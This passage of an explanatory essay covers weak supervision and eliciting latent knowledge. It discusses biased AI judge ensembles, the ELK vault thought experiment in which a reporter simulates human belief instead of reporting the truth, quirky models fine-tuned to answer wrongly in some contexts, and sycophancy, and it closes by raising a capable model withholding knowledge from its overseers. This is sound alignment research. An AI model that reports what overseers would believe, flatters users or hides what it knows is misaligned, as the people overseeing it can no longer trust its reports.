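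In a fair test of elicitation, researchers would fix every setting before comparing any results with correct answers. They could still use correct answers to measure the final score. They could also report the average score over all the settings they tried, which shows what a user could expect from choosing one at random.

### When nobody can supply a clean label

Mallen and Belrose treat supervising advanced AI as a problem of cost. In one of their examples, a model has written complicated software and may know whether the software contains a security flaw. Experts could find out, but it would be very expensive. In such cases even a few dozen clean labels are valuable, because researchers can use them to decide which of a probe's two outputs means "true", when to stop training, or whether the weak labels do more harm than good.

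The guards of the diamond may face the harder problem of having no trusted answers about the most complicated plans, whatever their budget. In Mallen and Belrose's terms, they could buy only weak labels, so they would have to choose their settings without clean ones.

The guards could fix the settings in advance using similar tasks with known answers, use a statistic that needs no labels, or use questions that are easy enough to check. *AgentSSL* (2026), a study of AI agents that build machine-learning models, warns that label-free statistics rest on assumptions that may not hold across datasets or models. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) takes the last approach to train probes that detect when a model is uncertain. It selects the settings that make a probe's confidence vary most on easy questions, and reports that this variation correlates well with performance.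 But finding that correlation required measuring performance, which the guards couldn't do for their hardest plans.

Clean labels are also needed to check such assumptions. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) considers language models that judge pairs of texts and may prefer a style, such as longer answers. The comparisons alone can't separate this preference from real differences in quality, so any correction for it relies on an assumption. A few trusted labels can test the assumption, but each test applies to only one judge, one kind of bias and one task.

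## What happens when all the cheap signals share a mistake?

Label models take agreement between sources as evidence that the sources are accurate. But sources can also agree because they all respond to something other than the truth.

Suppose three AI judges vote on whether answers to science questions are correct. Half of the answers are correct, and half have a persuasive style. The judges respond only to style. If votes, style and truth are all written as +1 or −1, each judge's votes have a correlation of 0.9 with style, so they match it 95% of the time. Style has a correlation of only 0.2 with truth, so it matches truth 60% of the time. Each judge is therefore right on 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 59% of the answers.

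The triplet method, which works out accuracies from how often pairs of sources agree, has only the votes. The average product of any two judges' votes is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so for each judge

*a*² = 0.81 × 0.81 / 0.81 = 0.81

This gives *a* = 0.9, or an accuracy of 95%. All three judges agree on 86% of the answers. For those answers, the label model gives their shared verdict a probability of more than 99.9%, but the judges are right only 60% of the time.

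The method has correctly measured how well each judge tracks the common cause of their agreement, but that cause is the style. More votes can't reveal the problem, because the judges' errors are independent given the style. The model fits the votes perfectly, and the only mistake is in what we take its hidden variable to represent.

Adding one good judge makes little difference. Suppose a fourth judge is right 80% of the time regardless of style. Its votes have a correlation of only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 with the style, so the triplet method estimates its accuracy at 56% when comparing it with two of the other judges. The weighted vote then gives it a weight of 0.24, compared with 2.94 for each of the three worse judges.

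If we added a fifth judge like the fourth, we could tell that something is wrong. These two would agree on 68% of the answers, but a model in which style is the only common cause predicts 51%. We could then infer that the votes have two common causes, but not which one is the truth.

### Modelling the shared cause

*CARE*, published in March 2026, combines AI judges using a method that allows for several hidden factors. The method starts from a matrix showing which pairs of judges still vary together after accounting for all the other judges. It then splits this matrix into a part for links between particular judges and a part for hidden factors that affect many judges, such as an answer's quality or length.

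The method still needs a rule for choosing which factor to treat as quality. By default it picks the one that explains most of the shared variation, on the assumption that quality affects the judges more than any bias does. In the example above, it would pick the style. The paper suggests either checking the factors against a small set of human ratings or preferring a factor that affects the judges about equally. If one style influences nearly all the judges, only the human ratings would help.

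The default assumption held on the paper's benchmarks. On the four scoring datasets where the method found more than one usable factor, the strongest factor predicted human scores best.

A second version of the method divides the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once we know both the answer's quality and the bias. It multiplies three scores, one from each group, and can use the averages of these products to recover the four combinations of good or bad answer and bias present or absent. It then needs a rule or some labelled examples to tell which combinations are good answers.

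On six scoring datasets, the first version reduced the average error by 12.75% compared with a majority vote. The largest reduction, on a set of rated chatbot replies, was 26.8% compared with the majority vote but only 8.4% compared with the best competing method. On five of six classification and preference datasets, one of the two versions was the most accurate method. The choice of version mattered a lot. On one set of human preferences, the second version scored 69.5% and the first 54.3%, well below the majority vote's 62.6%.

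In another experiment, real judges made the same mistake together. When an answer consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority of the judges accepted it as correct 67% of the time. The second version of CARE never accepted it and also rejected every answer that consisted of a semicolon, but for four other tricks it still accepted between 37% and 50% of the answers.

In a simulation where most of the judges' signals reflected only the bias, the first version's accuracy fell to chance as the bias grew stronger. The second version stayed accurate, but the experimenters had given it the correct grouping of judges and some labelled examples to identify the good answers.

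### Changing the style on purpose

Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that we can't always tell from judges' scores alone which factor is quality. In their model, the scores depend on two independent, normally distributed factors of equal strength, such as quality and length. We could replace these with "quality plus length" and "quality minus length", suitably scaled, and the scores would have the same distribution. Even with unlimited scores, we therefore couldn't tell which pair is real.

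Their method, named after the questioning of prospective jurors, gets the missing information from an experiment.

1. Rewrite some answers to change a surface feature, such as length or formatting, while keeping their quality the same.
2. Have the same judges score both versions, and subtract one score from the other. The quality cancels out, which leaves each judge's response to the surface feature.
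3. Find the combinations of scores that change most, and reduce their influence.
4. Weight the judges so that the final score varies a lot from answer to answer but little between an answer and its rewrite.

Suppose that adding bullet points raises the scores of judges A and B by 2 points each and leaves judge C's score unchanged. At full strength, step 3 removes whatever A's and B's scores have in common, so scores of 8, 6 and 5 become 1, −1 and 5. If A and B both responded to quality too, that information is also lost. If every judge responded only to style, as in the first example, the method could reveal the problem but couldn't recover the truth, because none of the scores would contain information about it.

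Shin and Sala compared their method with earlier ones, including CARE, on 12 datasets, and it did best on 11. Relative to the best earlier method on each dataset, it reduced the error on scoring tasks by 7.4% on average and raised accuracy on the other tasks by 2.2 points. The largest reduction was on Yelp reviews, where the average error fell from 0.694 stars to 0.508. (This is also a reduction of 26.8%, but relative to CARE instead of a majority vote.)

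Shin and Sala also measured how much the combined scores changed when an answer gained decorative formatting or a fake citation. Formatting changed VoirDire's scores by 0.304 points on average and CARE's by 0.418, while citations changed them by 0.234 and 0.286. CARE's own paper reports smaller changes on the same benchmark, 0.375 for formatting and 0.233 for citations, so VoirDire's advantage on citations may come from how Shin and Sala ran CARE.

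VoirDire assumes that the rewrites don't affect quality and that they cover the biases that matter. The rewrites don't have to match those biases exactly. When Shin and Sala calibrated the method on three other kinds of formatting, it kept between 72% and 81% of its benefit on the original kind and nearly all of its benefit on fake citations. But someone still has to suspect that appearance influences the judges.

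The method also relies on clean labels. Language models proposed between 12 and 53 kinds of rewrite for each dataset, and the method used a labelled validation set to choose two to six of them. That set contained 10–15% of the data or, for Yelp, 500 reviews.

### Why a human simulator can fit the labels better

In the vault example, the cheap signals are people's judgements of a video, and one tampered camera can mislead every viewer. Christiano and colleagues argue that training on such judgements can favour a human simulator, which reports what people would believe, over a direct translator, which reports what the model knows.

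Suppose the guards answer 1,000 questions about simple plans and get 20 wrong, all because a reflection made an empty pedestal look occupied. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 980, and training penalizes it for answering the other 20 correctly. The simulator has this advantage only when the errors are systematic. If the guards had instead pressed the wrong button 20 times at random, neither reporter could have predicted the slips, and both would have matched 980 labels.

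If the labels had no errors, the direct translator and the simulator would fit them equally well. Training would then tend towards whichever reporter is easier to learn, and Christiano and colleagues worry that this could still be the simulator. A direct translator has to convert the model's concepts into human ones, which could be very complicated if the model understands the world quite differently from us.

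The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a contest for ways around this problem. One strategy in ARC's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is actually happening. For example, the video could look identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different ones.

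This strategy changes the truth while keeping the appearance fixed, the reverse of VoirDire. It is much harder to use as a test, because the guards can't tell which of the two worlds they are looking at. Rewarding sensitivity alone isn't enough, because a reporter could earn the reward by letting its answers depend on an irrelevant hidden detail, such as the temperature of the vault.

### When training might still favour the translator

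Students do sometimes correct systematic errors, as the SentenceBERT student did with some of the reviews that the keyword rules had mislabelled. Whether the same could happen in the vault depends on how the model represents the plans.

Lang and colleagues' explanation of pseudolabel correction requires mislabelled examples to have correctly labelled neighbours, and the student to treat neighbours alike. A plan might remove the diamond and tamper with the camera. If the reporter works from features that describe where objects are, this plan is close to one in which a thief openly carries the diamond away, which the guards label correctly. A reporter that treats the two alike will report that the diamond is gone in both cases. If the features describe what the video looks like, the tampering plan is close to plans that leave the diamond safely in view, so treating neighbours alike would reinforce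 the mistake.

Charikar and colleagues' explanation applies only if the student can express the truth but not all of the supervisor's errors. A student trained on human writing may not meet this condition when the errors are human, because it may represent people's misconceptions well.

The kind of error also matters, because students copy errors that are easy to learn. Harris and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where the simple habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong explains many labels. If the guards made 20 unrelated mistakes, a reporter would have to learn 20 exceptions to match them, and stopping training early might prevent this. But the reporter only has to learn one simple rule, "believe the video", to reproduce the guards' mistake on every tampering plan.

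So we can expect weak training to favour the translator when people's errors are rare, varied and hard to predict, and when the truth is prominent in the model's representation. The errors caused by the tampered camera are neither rare, nor varied, nor hard to predict.

### Models trained to be wrong about some things

Researchers can test part of this problem with models trained to give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. The errors follow simple rules. On addition problems, for example, the model given Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.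 On reviews, it bases its judgment on whether the text contains any word from a list of positive words, much like a labelling function.

They trained linear probes on the models' activations with Alice's prompts and correct labels, then tested the probes on Bob's prompts. A probe could fit the training data by finding either the truth or what the model was about to say, since the two differ only on Bob's prompts.

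The probes usually tracked the truth in the middle layers, but in later layers some of them followed the model's output instead. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, measured by how well the probe ranked true statements above false ones.

In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and applied to Bob's hardest ones. This imitates overseers who can check only simple cases. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for one trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

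The choice of layer was important. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where the probe did almost as well on Alice's prompts as it did in the best layer. This rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts. But they proposed it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better in these experiments, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

The unsupervised methods did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap with only Alice's easy questions and 15% with all of Alice's and Bob's questions. But its probes rarely followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the method's advantage is this tendency to find the same feature in both contexts, not its ability to train without labels.

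They also tried to detect a model's untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the probes' outputs in every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs for new questions were by comparison. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did noticeably worse on the three datasets where the model had not learned to answer very differently for the two names, which suggests that it was responding mainly to the change in behaviour rather than just to the name "Bob".

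Researchers still use quirky models as a benchmark, for instance in *MechELK* (2026), a paper on finding latent knowledge in models' internal activations. Quirky models show that a model can keep a usable representation of the truth while it outputs something else. But these models are a favourable case, because brief fine-tuning on a narrow task may leave most of the original model intact. When Mallen and colleagues updated all the parameters instead of a small set of added ones, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

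More importantly, the probes learned only from correct labels, so the experiment doesn't test what a probe would learn if the people labelling the easy questions shared a misconception. It tests whether a probe trained on trustworthy answers to easy questions generalizes to hard questions in an untrustworthy context.

### Biases that more weak labels can't remove

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* analyses what happens when the labels are biased. It treats a pretrained model as a mixture of "concepts", or ways of answering, and assumes that alignment only has to change how often the model uses each one. The weak supervisor produces labels using the right mixture of concepts but carries out each one imperfectly.

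A student trained directly on the weak labels learns the supervisor's errors along with the concepts. Label refinement, in which the pretrained model infers the concept from the weak labels and generates new labels, can introduce a different error. If the model assigns 90% probability to the right concept, about one in ten new labels comes from a wrong concept, however many labels it generates. Under the paper's assumptions, neither method converges to the right answers.

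The paper also describes an idealized procedure that does converge. It learns the concepts from the pretrained model and their proportions from the weak labels, matches the two sets of concepts, and combines them. In a small test, GPT-4o mini had to learn a persona from the outputs of weaker models. Training it directly on those outputs made its answers less accurate, while refinement kept them accurate but didn't fully transfer the persona. A simplified version of the idealized procedure transferred the persona and kept the answers accurate.

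The matching step works only if the supervisor's version of each concept is closer to the original than to any other concept. This could fail for latent knowledge. If the model has one concept for "what is true" and another for "what people believe", sincere but mistaken human answers may be closer to the second. The procedure would then select the human simulator.

### Telling the model how it is being judged

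In evaluation-conditioned training (Harris et al., August 2026), each training prompt describes the evaluator whose feedback the model is getting. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. Unlike a student trained on a label model's output, this model is given the description along with the feedback and has to learn how the two are related.

In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on political writing with four kinds of slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the slant. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which it had not seen in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its paired responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels. The original model had scored 82.0%, so labeling the slant prevented slightly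 less than half of the drop.

The second experiment tested sycophancy. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with it earned *s*, the evaluator's "suggestibility". In training, *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt included its value. At test time, the prompt gave a suggestibility of zero. The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without this information. However, the result varied widely between runs, and in three of the nine, training did not overcome the model's original sycophancy.

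The model had already received more reward for honest corrections whenever *s* was below 1. The experiment therefore shows that a model can continue a trend across evaluators of varying quality, but not that it can avoid a mistake that all of its evaluators make.

In the vault, the guards could use this method by labeling some answers "based on the video alone" and others "based on a physical inspection", then asking the model how an observer who can't be fooled would answer. They would need to know, at least in general terms, how their supervision can go wrong. The method also depends on what the model has learned to associate with a perfect observer. If all its examples of good evaluators are people, it may only learn to simulate a better-informed person.

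### A student with no stake in the result

Theories of weak supervision treat a student as a function fitted to labels. The student's mistakes come from its data, representation and training method, so a theorist can predict them without asking what the student would gain from them. The sources of the labels are also passive, since a keyword rule doesn't change its votes when a label model gives it more weight. Even the quirky models had no incentive to hide the right answers from a probe, because their fine-tuning rewarded only what they said. These theories leave out the possibility that a more capable model has goals its overseers would change if they knew what it knew, and therefore withholds that knowledge.
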